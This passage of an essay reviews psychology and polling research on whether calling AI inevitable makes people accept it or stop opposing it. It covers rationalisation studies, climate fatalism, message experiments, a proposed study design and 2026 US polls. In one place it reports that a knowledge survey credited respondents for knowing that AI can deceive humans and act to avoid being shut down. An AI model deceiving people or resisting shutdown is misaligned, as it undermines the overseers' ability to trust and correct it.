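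The shift also appeared among people who disapproved of Trump's performance at the inauguration and among those who said they had learned nothing new about him, so new information probably doesn't explain it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* (2018), the change seemed to depend on how real the presidency felt. Laurin concludes that polls about a proposed measure will overestimate opposition to it once it takes effect.

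Public attitudes shift more after some legal changes than others. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court's decision in Roe v. Wade, but that the court's legalisation of same-sex marriage shifted attitudes less.

Sometimes the losing side becomes more hostile. After the American election of November 2020, several days passed before news organisations declared Joe Biden the winner. In *When election expectations fail*, Grant, Flores and colleagues randomly assigned people to answer a survey either in the first days after the vote or in the following week, when the result was known, and 1,236 took part. On a five-point scale, Republicans' confidence that officials had counted the votes correctly fell from 2.99 to 2.79, while Democrats' rose from 3.92 to 4.37. Republicans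 also felt worse about the election once the result was known.

This doesn't contradict Laurin's result, because people can doubt a count and still come to think better of the winner, and Grant and colleagues did not ask how desirable a Biden presidency would be. But it points to a reaction that the laboratory experiments left out, which is rejecting the claim that the outcome is settled. Republicans could do this because their candidate insisted that he had won, while the students facing fee rises had no rival authority telling them that the trustees were lying.

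The research on rationalisation also comes from a small group of people. Kay co-wrote the 2002 and 2012 papers, Laurin led the 2012 paper and wrote the 2018 one, and *Rationalization*, a page from Laurin's Magic Lab, lists further work by the same people. A successful exact repeat of the fee or speed-limit experiment by a separate team, with several hundred people in each group, would be stronger support than agreement among related studies. Wilson and colleagues came closest to an outside test of anticipatory rationalisation and found the effect only at extreme odds.

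### What a forecast reveals about the forecaster

Listeners also judge the person making a prediction. Stavrova (2019), in *Social Perception of Forecasters*, tested this before a Dutch referendum on a law giving the security services more power to monitor people online. In the experiment, 296 students read about a legal expert called Paul. Half read that he expected voters to reject the law, and half that he expected it to survive and take effect. The students were not told which outcome he wanted.

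The students inferred Paul's support for the law from his forecast. They rated his support at 5.8 out of 9 if he expected the law to take effect and 3.6 if he didn't. The difference was 1.3 standard deviations, so the average student who read that he expected it to take effect saw him as keener on the law than about 90% of the other group did. Students also thought he was more right-wing if he expected the law to take effect.

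Paul's forecast did not detectably change the students' own opinion of the law or whether they planned to vote. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether a prediction discourages political action, and its sample was large enough to detect most effects of a third of a standard deviation or more. But Stavrova did not check whether the forecast changed what students expected to happen, and one expert's opinion is much weaker than a claim of certainty.

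Another experiment covered 28 predictions on subjects from the weather to a cure for cancer. People usually assumed that forecasters wanted what they predicted, with an average effect of about half a standard deviation. The assumption was strongest for outcomes that divided opinion, such as election results. It largely disappeared when nearly everyone wanted the same thing, so people did not tend to think that someone who predicted greater income inequality favoured it.

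Predictions about AGI could fall into either group. Many people would expect a company leader to want AGI, so they could mistake a leader's confident warning for enthusiasm. A forecast that AI will kill everyone shouldn't sound like enthusiasm, because hardly anybody wants that.

People may also assume that someone who doubts a cause will succeed cares less about it, which could silence opponents of AI. Stavrova told 192 people about a man called Jack, who supported a political party and approved of its programme. They thought he was less eager for the party to win, identified with it less and was less likely to vote for it when he rated its chances as very slim than when he rated them as very good. These differences were about half a standard deviation or slightly more. Campaigners who admit that their push for a pause on AI will probably fail may therefore look half-hearted to other campaigners,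 and may learn to sound more hopeful than they feel.

### Climate change

Climate change is more like AI than a speed limit is, because it is gradual and worldwide, and no single vote will settle it. Many people also say it is too late to stop. Using surveys from several countries, Mayer and Smith (2019) found in *Unstoppable climate change?* that people who thought climate change was unstoppable were less likely than others to change their behaviour or to be willing to pay to limit it. Fatalism might have caused the inaction or followed from it. The Australian survey by Hornsey and colleagues suggests that both can happen, since it found that belief in the climate movement and the intention to act influenced each other.

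Experiments could settle the direction of causation. The largest set, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. For example, some people read alarming facts about the effects of climate change, and others wrote a letter to a member of a future generation. The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information online, and effort. They measured effort with a tedious task of picking out certain numbers from a page, and paid for a tree for each page completed.

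The most effective intervention for belief raised it by 2.3%, and the most effective one for policy support raised it by 2.6%. Alarming facts raised willingness to share information by 12.1%. No intervention increased the number of trees people earned, and several reduced it. Perhaps people who had spent time on a reading or writing exercise had less patience for the number task. Researchers who measured only attitudes and sharing would have thought that some interventions increased action.

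None of the 11 interventions told people that climate change was unstoppable, so the experiment doesn't directly test fatalism. Alarming facts about a danger are different from a claim that nobody can prevent it. One intervention made the opposite case, giving examples of collective action that had worked, including the recovery of the ozone layer, but it did not persuade people to do more of the tree-planting task. A brief message of despair may not reduce effort much either, though people do not always respond equally to good and bad news.

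People also underestimate how many others support climate policy. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) surveyed 6,119 Americans for *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support by nearly half*. Between 66% and 80% of Americans supported the major climate policies in the survey, such as a carbon tax, but on average people guessed that only 37% to 43% did. Princeton students made the same mistake about drinking. The survey is good evidence that a majority can wrongly believe it is a minority, but it doesn't show that this belief makes people less active.

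Vlasceanu and colleagues also tried correcting that kind of mistake, by showing people how many others in their country regarded climate change as an emergency. Like some of their other interventions, this did not increase effort on the tree-planting task. In the Hong Kong study, some students became less likely to march after learning that turnout would be higher than they thought. Together, these results suggest that telling people that others share their concern or plan to take part is not enough to get them to act.

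Another line of climate research concerns "when, not if", a phrase also common in talk about AGI. In 2015 the psychologists Ballard and Lewandowsky reported that people took climate change more seriously when the uncertainty was about timing. For example, a scientist could say that the sea will rise by half a metre at some point between 2050 and 2080, or that it will have risen by 30 to 70 centimetres by 2065. The first wording makes the rise sound certain. Sleeth-Keppler, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2019), in *Does ‘When’ really feel more certain than ‘If’?*, report two failures to replicate the result. Ballard and Lewandowsky both co-wrote the 2019 paper.

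### What carries over to AI

Because experts disagree about AGI, few people are likely to become as nearly certain of it as Laurin's drivers and Wilson's students were when they came to accept an outcome. People in these experiments discounted even a computer's exact odds and a forecast from their own university's trustees. They would probably discount a company leader's prediction at least as much, especially if they assume that the leader wants AGI. These results suggest that a single statement that AGI is inevitable would usually have little effect, and would annoy some of the people who believe that governments could still prevent it. Hearing the claim from many sources for ten years could have more effect, but nobody in these experiments heard a claim more than a few times.

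Because AI spreads gradually, people are more likely to rationalise particular systems than AGI in general. AGI may never have a clear start date, but a hospital introduces an AI system for sorting emergency patients on a specific day. If Laurin is right, the nurses will think somewhat better of the system the following week, even if it works no better than they expected. A staff survey from the month before would then overstate their continuing opposition. Acceptance could build up through hundreds of such introductions without anyone deciding that AGI is a good idea.

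A company might also announce that it has built AGI. Opponents could still dispute that the matter was settled, as Republicans did after the 2020 election. They could reply that the system didn't meet their definition of AGI.

A speed limit affects every driver in much the same way, whereas AI could put a court interpreter out of work while saving a deaf man the money he spends on interpreters. Like the frequent drivers, the court interpreter has a strong reason to react one way or the other. Someone who expects AGI to make little difference to their own life is more like the neutral voters in 2000, and may not react at all. The average effect across the whole public could therefore be close to zero even if inevitability claims had a large effect on the people with the most to lose, who are also the most likely to campaign.

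Surveys will probably find that people who expect AGI also like the idea more, but that would not prove rationalisation. Kay and colleagues review earlier surveys, on subjects from elections to the environment, that found average correlations of 0.40 to 0.54 between how likely people thought an outcome was and how much they wanted it. Part of that correlation must come from wishful thinking, in which people expect what they already want.

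Preventing any fraction of a degree of warming does some good, so someone who has given up on a particular climate target still has a reason to act. If one uncontrolled superintelligent system could cause a catastrophe, preventing nine out of ten such systems might achieve much less. A person who believed that somebody was bound to build the tenth would have a stronger reason to give up than a climate fatalist has, unless they thought the extra time was valuable in itself.

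## Experiments on messages about AI

No published experiment seems to have told some people that AI is unstoppable and then measured whether they supported regulation less, did less to oppose AI or became more willing to use it. Researchers have tested many other messages about AI, including promises, warnings, predicted arrival dates and appeals to beat China. Inevitability claims usually come with one or more of these messages, so the experiments give some idea of how people would respond to such claims. But in every experiment, something other than inevitability could explain the result.

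### When AI will arrive

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang came closest. They gave Americans different forecasts of when "transformative AI" would arrive, ranging from 2026 to 2060. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) puts the sample at 2,440 adults. People who read the earlier dates worried slightly more about losing their jobs to automation, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). But they did not expect job losses meaningfully sooner, and their support for government responses such as retraining hardly changed.

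A forecast of 2026 and a forecast of 2060 both imply that AI will arrive, so comparing them shows only the effect of the date. Retraining isn't resistance, because it helps workers live with automation, and someone who thought AI was unstoppable might want more retraining.

The most useful result is that a forecast of imminent AI barely changed people's estimates of when job losses would happen. They may not have believed the forecast, or may not have thought that transformative AI would put many people out of work. A claim that AI is inevitable could likewise have little effect. Researchers who hadn't checked whether participants believed the claim might then wrongly conclude that believing it is harmless.

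### Promises and warnings

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. A control group read no message. Everyone else read a statement by an imaginary politician about AI and automation, and had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing.

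The statement had three versions. The optimistic politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to keep the country at the cutting edge. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one said the future was uncertain and promised to do both. Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene, and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org, each matching one of the statements. The table gives the control group's answers and the change, in percentage points, after each statement.

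| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No clear change |

After the balanced statement, more people wanted politicians to act, but fewer were willing to sign a petition. A survey that asked only for opinions would have missed the second effect. The fall in willingness came from people who had no clear view of AI beforehand. There are two possible explanations that don't require anyone to believe AI is unstoppable. The politician had promised to deal with the problem, so a petition may have seemed unnecessary, or the emphasis on uncertainty may have made people reluctant to commit themselves.

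The drop in signatures was also not always a drop in resistance, because one of the petitions was in favour of AI. The balanced statement mainly reduced support for that petition. The optimistic statement mainly reduced support for the pessimistic petition, by 2.3 points, making it the closest thing in the experiment to a message that discouraged opposition. But it also told people that AI would make them richer, which could be enough on its own to make them stop opposing it.

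These figures measure what people said they would do. About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign, but only around 3% did. Battiston and colleagues could not match the real signatures to the statements people had read, so nobody knows whether the statements affected how many people signed.

The effects on opinion did not last. When 2,991 of the participants answered again about two months later, the groups no longer differed in whether they wanted politicians to intervene. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the American election and the German government had collapsed, and either event could have outweighed the effect of a short text about robots.

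Changing people's beliefs about AI can have little effect on their support for regulating it. In a separate experiment, reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly gave 2,142 Americans a text about AI's environmental benefits, a text about its energy use and emissions, or no text. Participants answered on scales from −100 to 100. The negative text lowered their view of AI's environmental impact by 29 points but raised their support for regulating AI companies by only 5.4. Support in the control group already averaged 42.

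The positive text raised people's view of AI's environmental impact by 21 points. It lowered support for regulation by 4.2 points, which the paper's abstract lists as a finding, although a change that small could be due to chance. If a claim that AI is inevitable worked similarly, it would have to shift beliefs a great deal to change support for a law even slightly.

Brodeur and colleagues also asked about using AI. People who read the negative text said they would use it less in future, by 9.3 points, but they were no less keen on an AI-enabled thermostat. The positive text made people keener on AI thermostats, fridges and washing machines, but had no clear effect on their plans to use AI in general. It was about saving energy in buildings, so it gave people a specific reason to want the appliances, which a bare statement that AI is coming would not do.

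Some messages about AI sound more like claims of inevitability than they are. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested what communication researchers call a "Pandora's box" frame, which presents a technology as out of control. In March 2020 they asked 1,936 American adults whether they supported developing AI, funding it and banning it. Before answering, some read a sentence saying that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". Others read a sentence saying that it could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, and the rest read both sentences or neither.

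On a scale from 0 to 4, support for AI averaged 2.41 after the warning, 2.50 with no message and 2.59 after the hopeful sentence. Only the difference between the warning and the hopeful sentence was statistically significant, and it was less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Although the frame is named after Pandora's box, the warning does not address whether anyone could stop AI.

More specific warnings can have clearer effects. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) describes experiments in which people who read about campaigns using AI to deceive voters became more supportive of stopping AI development and use altogether. Support was already high, with 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats in one control group favouring a ban. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and others in which workers watched a video of a language model doing the main task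 of their own occupation. The video affected support for regulating AI and taxing automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. It is also a kind of evidence that automation is coming, since workers who watch it learn both that AI threatens their own jobs and that the threat is already here.

Some critics of AI companies worry that warnings of doom distract the public from present harms such as bias and disinformation. An experiment with more than 10,000 people found no sign that they do, according to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*. Participants who read about future catastrophes became more concerned about them but still cared more about present harms.

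Nearly all these messages take only a minute or two to read, and a longer presentation may change views more. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard, where Soares argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone and Kestin raised objections. Respondents' average estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who strongly agreed that preventing extinction should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

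The audience did not seem to despair, but they had chosen to attend, there was no control group, and some may have given the answers they thought the speaker wanted. The question also asked them to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded, so someone could answer 95% and still think governments could prevent the disaster by impeding the companies.

Promises and warnings mainly change *B*, the benefit of success in the efficacy formula. An inevitability claim should mainly lower *p*, the chance of making a difference. If a speech warns about AI and also calls it unstoppable, the two effects could cancel out.

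### Losing to China

The argument that China will win if America slows down is closer to the inevitability claim, because it implies that restraint would achieve nothing. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports an experiment conducted before ChatGPT was released. All the American participants first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with both countries spending billions of dollars on weapons, surveillance and propaganda. Some then read one of three short news articles. One quoted a national security official and said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead. Another quoted Elon Musk and said the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning and included an appeal by Stephen Hawking to use AI for the good of all people.

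Neither the call to stay ahead of China nor Hawking's appeal changed people's views much. The article quoting Musk lowered agreement that America should invest more in military AI by 27%, but had no clear effect on support for co-operating with China. Hawking's appeal carried the same warning about war, so the difference may have more to do with Musk, or with chance, than with the argument.

The experiment cannot show how the idea of a race affects people, because even the control group read that one was beginning. It shows only the effect of reading one more article. The article about staying ahead also recommended spending, and did not say that China would build the technology whatever America did. People could accept it and still want strict safety laws at home. Many saw no conflict between competing and co-operating. Of those who agreed that the two countries should co-operate, 29% also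 agreed that America should spend more on military AI, and across the whole sample the answers to the two questions were almost unrelated.

A better test would describe a domestic safety law to all participants and tell a random half that China will not adopt one. Pollsters have instead asked everyone in a sample about the trade-off between safety and competitiveness. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in March 2025 a majority of 2,299 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive. This suggests that the argument doesn't persuade most voters, but without a comparison group the poll can't show how many it does persuade.

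In a late 2021 experiment, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to send emails about AI policy to about 7,300 American state legislators, inviting them to a webinar. They randomly varied whether an email stressed technological competition or ethics, and whether it contained a story, expert information or only some background on the think tank. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

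The full paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, measures whether legislators' offices clicked on the links or signed up for the webinar. Compared with emails with only background information, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories increased it by 34%. These are relative increases, so they could be small in absolute terms. For example, a rise from three offices in a hundred to four is a 33% increase. Emails about competition did as well as emails about ethics in both parties. Offices in states that had not yet passed laws on AI were more likely to respond, as were those in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions.

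In 2021, emails about the race with China got no more attention from legislators than emails about a wrongful arrest. The experiment measured only attention, though. A legislator who clicks on a link about Chinese competition may be planning to subsidise AI companies, regulate them, or just read about China. Schiff and Schiff did not compare the recipients' votes or bills, and none of the emails claimed that regulation was futile.

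### Whether people are in control

The FrameWorks Institute, a non-profit that researches how to talk about social problems, has tested messages that bear more directly on efficacy. Its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three online experiments with 7,867 American adults in 2022 and 2023. The messages were mostly about bias. Some told people that "together, we can create a better future" in which AI serves the public, and one described only how society was failing. Participants then rated statements such as "I am optimistic that we, as a society, can reduce bias in AI". They also said how much they would support halting the use and development of AI at existing companies until an independent assessment had dealt with any concerns.

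The questions in these experiments would nearly suit a study of inevitability, but none of the messages said that AI was beyond anyone's control. The closest finding is in FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). Explaining that people choose the data, write the programs and interpret the results made participants less likely to think that AI can function without humans. This isn't the same as believing that AI's future is open, because a person can accept that humans run AI systems and still think that nobody can stop the companies building them.

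In focus groups and interviews, the researchers also told people that AI finds patterns in large amounts of data and has no human awareness. Some participants who had argued that AI might one day take over then began to describe it as something people could control. This part of the study had no control group. The explanation also made people feel more able to influence AI, which should encourage resistance, while making AI seem less frightening, which should discourage it. This combination suited FrameWorks, which wanted to turn attention from "dystopian" fears to present harms, but it makes it harder to tell whether a sense of control leads people to act.

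### An experiment that would isolate inevitability

To separate the effect of inevitability from the effects of benefit, threat and rivalry, researchers would have to use messages that describe the same technology, with the same advantages and dangers, and differ only in what people could do about it. If AGI is inevitable, somebody is equally likely to build it whether or not governments try to stop it. Researchers could give both probabilities in the messages, as in the invented figures below.

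| Group | Chance of AGI this century if nothing changes | Chance if governments try to stop it | Can laws delay it or make it safer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Likely | 90% | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Preventable | 90% | 20% | Yes |
| Inevitable | 90% | 90% | Yes |
| Inevitable because of China | 90% | 90%, because China would build it | Yes |
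| Futile | 90% | 90% | No |

The main comparison is between the group who read that AGI is preventable and the group who read that it is inevitable. Both read the same forecast for the present course, so if the inevitable group does less, the cause is probably the claim that governments cannot stop AGI. The futile group would show whether people do even less after reading that laws cannot even delay AGI or make it safer. The China group would show whether blaming a rival has any further effect.

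The group who read only that AGI is likely provides a baseline for the other two. Suppose 20% of the preventable group write to a legislator, compared with 15% of both the likely group and the inevitable group. Then calling AGI inevitable discouraged people no more than calling it likely, but hearing that governments could stop it led some people to write who otherwise wouldn't have. In that case, it would matter more for campaigners to explain how a halt could work than to rebut inevitability claims.

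All the forecasts should come from the same source. Since Stavrova's students assumed that a forecaster wanted what he predicted, the text should say that the forecasters disagree about whether AGI would be good. Nobody knows the true odds, so the researchers would also have to tell all participants at the end that the figures were made up for the study.

The next step is to check participants' beliefs. Future of Life Institute (2025) has asked Americans whether they think somebody will develop superhuman AI or whether technical limits or governments will prevent it. A more precise version would ask for the chance of AGI if nothing changes and the chance if the major governments try hard to prevent it. Someone who answers 80% and 75% thinks AGI is almost inevitable, while someone who answers 80% and 30% thinks it is likely but preventable. If the gap between the two answers doesn't differ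 between the two main groups, the message has failed, and the other results can't show the effect of believing that AGI is inevitable.

The check should also include questions about how beneficial and how dangerous AGI would be. If people who read that AGI is inevitable also come to see it as more dangerous, perhaps because an unstoppable thing sounds frightening, the experiment no longer separates inevitability from threat. Answering these questions might itself prompt people to act, so only a random half of each group should get them before the main outcomes are measured.

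Researchers could measure attitudes with existing questions. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) has one set on slowing AI down and another on banning AI that is smarter than humans. Asking beforehand whether people want their country to work with others even if it loses some sovereignty, as *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does, would also help. People who already reject international co-operation may respond to the claim about China very differently from people who favour co-operation.

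The most important outcomes are actions. Each participant could receive a $5 bonus and choose whether to keep it, give it to a group campaigning to restrict AI or give it to one promoting AI. They could then sign a real petition, which takes seconds, or write to their legislator, which takes ten minutes. Each participant would need a unique link so that researchers could match actions to messages, which Battiston and colleagues could not do. If inevitability claims work by weakening people's belief that they can make a difference, they should reduce letters more than signatures. To measure readiness to use AI, the researchers could offer a choice between a month's chatbot subscription and a gift card of slightly lower value.

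Such a study would have to be large. If 3% of people sign a petition after one message and 2% after another, researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or nearly 23,000 people for six groups. A study that measured donations would probably need fewer people, because more of them would give something. A smaller version could keep only the likely, preventable and inevitable groups.

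The researchers should contact everyone again after two weeks and after three months, and pay enough to bring most of them back, because only about a quarter of Battiston's participants took part in the follow-up. Some people should also receive their message every week for two months, since a claim that has no effect the first time may have one by the eighth. The researchers could run a smaller version with legislators, using Schiff and Schiff's method. They would send real experts' opposing views on whether a state law could make a difference, then record which offices asked for a briefing on a bill and which legislators later sponsored one.

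## Surveys of people who expect advanced AI

Most American adults expect advanced AI, and most also want it restrained. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, reports a survey of 2,000 adults conducted by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Three-quarters thought somebody would develop expert-level AI, meaning AI that works independently and matches skilled human experts at a wide range of tasks, and 67% thought somebody would develop superhuman AI. About half expected expert-level AI within two years and superhuman AI within five. Yet 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers had proved the technology safe.

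So people can expect advanced AI and still tell pollsters that they want strict rules. The expectation could still make them support rules less than they otherwise would, or make them less willing to act on that support.

### The sponsor and the wording

The Future of Life Institute, which sponsored the survey, campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and its summary of the results leans toward that position. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) puts support for the "status quo of fast, unregulated development" at only 5%. That figure counts only people who said companies should develop AI as quickly as possible. Others chose development through normal business processes, which is arguably a better description of the status quo. Together, the two answers drew 17% for expert-level AI and 16% for superhuman AI, still a small minority.

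People could also support several approaches at once. Among those who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both. Some of the 73% may similarly have been agreeing with whatever sounded sensible. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) paired most policies with the strongest objection to them and asked people to choose, which made it harder to simply agree. In that survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, voters preferred required safeguards to both a ban and no regulation.

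Before saying whether anyone would develop superhuman AI, respondents read a description of it, which may have affected their answers. They read that several companies intended to build it, that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that there was controversy about whether anyone should build it. Someone who had never thought about the subject might reasonably conclude that it would be built. Everyone read the same text, so the survey can't show how many would have expected superhuman AI without it.

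### People who know more about AI

Bryson Gillette also tested people's knowledge with 16 questions about what AI can already do, such as whether it can translate text (scored as yes) or feel genuine emotions (scored as no). The highest scorers were the most likely to expect advanced AI and the most likely to want it restrained. In the table, "hold back" means that developers should never build the technology, or should build it only after showing that it is safe and controllable.

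| Knowledge score | Share of sample | Expect expert-level AI | Hold back expert-level AI | Expect superhuman AI | Hold back superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (12–16 correct) | 24% | 86% | 71% | 77% | 72% |
| Moderate (8–11) | 61% | 74% | 58% | 66% | 64% |
| Low (0–7) | 15% | 59% | 45% | 54% | 49% |

If expecting AI made people resigned to it, the pattern should be the opposite. But the test gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down. Anyone who has read about those abilities has also read some of the best arguments for strict rules, so the score partly measures how alarmed people are about AI.

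Age may also explain some of the pattern. Nearly half of the high scorers were 55 or older. People of that age were more likely than younger adults to expect superhuman AI (70% compared with 64%), and they were overrepresented among those who wanted to hold it back. One view need not have caused the other, since people may hold them for separate reasons. For example, a retired teacher might expect superhuman AI because she follows the news, and want it restrained because she has little to gain from it.

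People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert gave different answers from those who did well on the test. Only 59% of them expected superhuman AI, and 46% supported unrestricted development, one of the highest figures for any group. They were more likely than others to use AI every day or work in technology, so self-interest could explain their support. Still, here too the group more sceptical about superhuman AI was more in favour of unrestricted development.

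### Why these totals leave the cause open

All these figures compare groups. Learning whether people who expect AI are less supportive of regulation requires comparing individuals, and the published results don't break down answers to one question by answers to the other. Since 75% expected expert-level AI and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, at least 48% must have done both, but the totals fit all three of the cases below.

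| Possible relationship | Support among the 75% who expect expert-level AI | Support among the other 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting AI goes with much less support | 64% | 100% |
| Expecting AI makes no difference | 73% | 73% |
| Expecting AI goes with much more support | 97% | 0% |

The first and last rows are the mathematical extremes, and the true figure is surely between them. Even at the least favourable extreme, nearly two-thirds of the people who expected expert-level AI wanted strict rules for it.

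Individual answers would narrow this down, but the survey asked people what they thought would happen, not whether it was inevitable. Bryson Gillette still writes of the "perceived inevitability of development". Half of the respondents expected companies to develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards, which sounds more like a judgment on politicians than on technology. The alternatives were that technical limits or the government would prevent it. Someone could reject both because they think Congress is too close to the industry, and still believe that a different Congress could stop it.

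Strong support for rules among true fatalists would not prove that fatalism is harmless, because they might support the rules even more strongly, and do more to get them, if they thought they could win. A survey can't measure that difference directly.

### Surveys that compare individuals

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 American adults between 17 February and 20 March 2026, asking how they expected AI to affect the country and whether the government had done enough to regulate it. It did not ask whether they expected advanced AI to arrive. Among those who expected AI's impact over the next ten years to be very negative, 83% said the government had done too little, compared with 57% of those who expected equal amounts of good and harm and 43% of those who expected a very positive impact.

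The efficacy formula would predict this if *B*, the benefit of success, differed among people, because those who fear more harm have more to gain from rules. The finding gives no information about *p*, the chance of making a difference.

Trust in government is a slightly closer measure of *p*, since a person who trusts regulators presumably thinks they can do their job. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* found, in a nationally representative American survey from 2023, that people who trusted the government more were more likely to support both slowing AI down and banning advanced forms of it, while those who trusted AI companies or AI itself more were less likely to. The result for trust in government fits the idea that people ask for more when they think somebody can deliver it. But trust also covers honesty and good intentions, and a person can trust the US government completely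 and still believe that China will build superintelligence anyway.

A German study found something similar and also shows why it is hard to tell which way the cause runs. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people aged 14 and over, which the German government commissioned in June 2023. Interviewers asked whether there should be legal requirements for AI, and whether the European Union's planned AI law was appropriate, too strict or not strict enough. Support for legal requirements varied strongly with people's views of the EU law and the party they intended to vote for.

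Cremaschi and colleagues drew these links as a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which answers help to predict which others. They used a computer to choose most of the arrows but ruled some out in advance. For example, no arrow could run from a person's opinion of AI to their political orientation. That is reasonable, but it means the arrows partly reflect the researchers' assumptions. The interviewers also asked people whether they feared that AI would become uncontrollable, which is a different question from whether anyone could prevent its development. The interviews took place only seven months after the launch of ChatGPT, when far fewer people had used such systems.

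### American polls from 2026

Polls on the pace of AI progress gave fairly steady results through 2026. In March, Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 6,594 Americans about the current pace, and 57% said it was too fast. In a YouGov (2026) poll for The Economist from 9 to 11 May, 71% said so. Most of the gap may come from the answer options. YouGov's three answers (too fast, about right and too slow) add up to 100%, whereas 15% of Blue Rose's respondents said they weren't sure. Excluding them raises Blue Rose's figure to 67%.

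*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported in early October that 64% of respondents to a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC said AI was developing too fast. By then, the heads of several AI companies had publicly called for a slowdown. Pollsters' methods differ too much to rule out a small change in opinion, but there is no sign that these calls produced a surge of public support for slowing down, perhaps because most people who could be persuaded already had been.

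The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides better evidence of change because it reports a second survey of the same people, 1,320 adults questioned between 16 June and 19 July. The share who said the government had done too little rose from 65% to 68%, a difference that could be due to chance. The second survey ended before the September calls for a slowdown, so it can't show their effect either.

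Answers vary more when pollsters ask about stopping AI. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll on pausing development. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) covers a newer survey by Bryson Gillette, which defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) presents a Blue Rose poll about the futures that AI companies hope for.

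| Source | Pollster and date | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 1,320 adults | Whether the government has done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI | 68% too little |
| Landymore | Politico, September 2026 | Over 2,000 adults | Whether AI is now advanced enough that development should pause outright | 48% agreed |
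| Mousicos | Bryson Gillette, late September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% opposed |
| Teslo | Blue Rose, published November 2026 | Just over 2,000 adults | Pushing a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% would push it |

The button question is the most interesting of these because it assumes that stopping AI would work. Respondents don't have to consider whether China would cheat or Congress would pass the law. Someone who thinks a pause would be futile could still push the button, so the question is a fairly clean measure of what people want. The button drew ten points more support than the pause in Politico's poll. Some of that gap may come from people who want AI stopped but think a pause would be futile. However, the polls came from different firms at different times, and some people may have objected to a pause for other reasons. A pollster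 could settle this by asking the same people both questions.

The button also offers no middle option. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans polled that September want to slow AI development but not stop it. Someone who would choose "slow down" from a longer list may push the button when the only alternative is to let AI development continue unchecked. They may also assume that the button would block future chatbots but leave today's available, which is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up AI.

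The same Blue Rose poll offers some evidence on rationalisation. If people were talking themselves into liking the future that the companies predict, that future should be fairly popular by now. Teslo reports that 65% rejected a world without work and only 20% welcomed it, while 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, although both were meant to be good outcomes. People may have nothing to rationalise yet because they do not believe the predictions, but there is little sign that years of confident forecasts have made this future attractive.

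*Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*, a commentary in Social Europe, argues that Europeans want guardrails for a technology they are still judging, and that a total ban would be popular only briefly because people see AI's uses. If so, Europeans who oppose a ban may simply not want one, and pollsters should hesitate to attribute their answers to fatalism.

### Whether people think anyone could stop it

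None of these polls asked whether governments could stop advanced AI if they tried. Several asked related questions, and readers can easily mistake the answers for fatalism.

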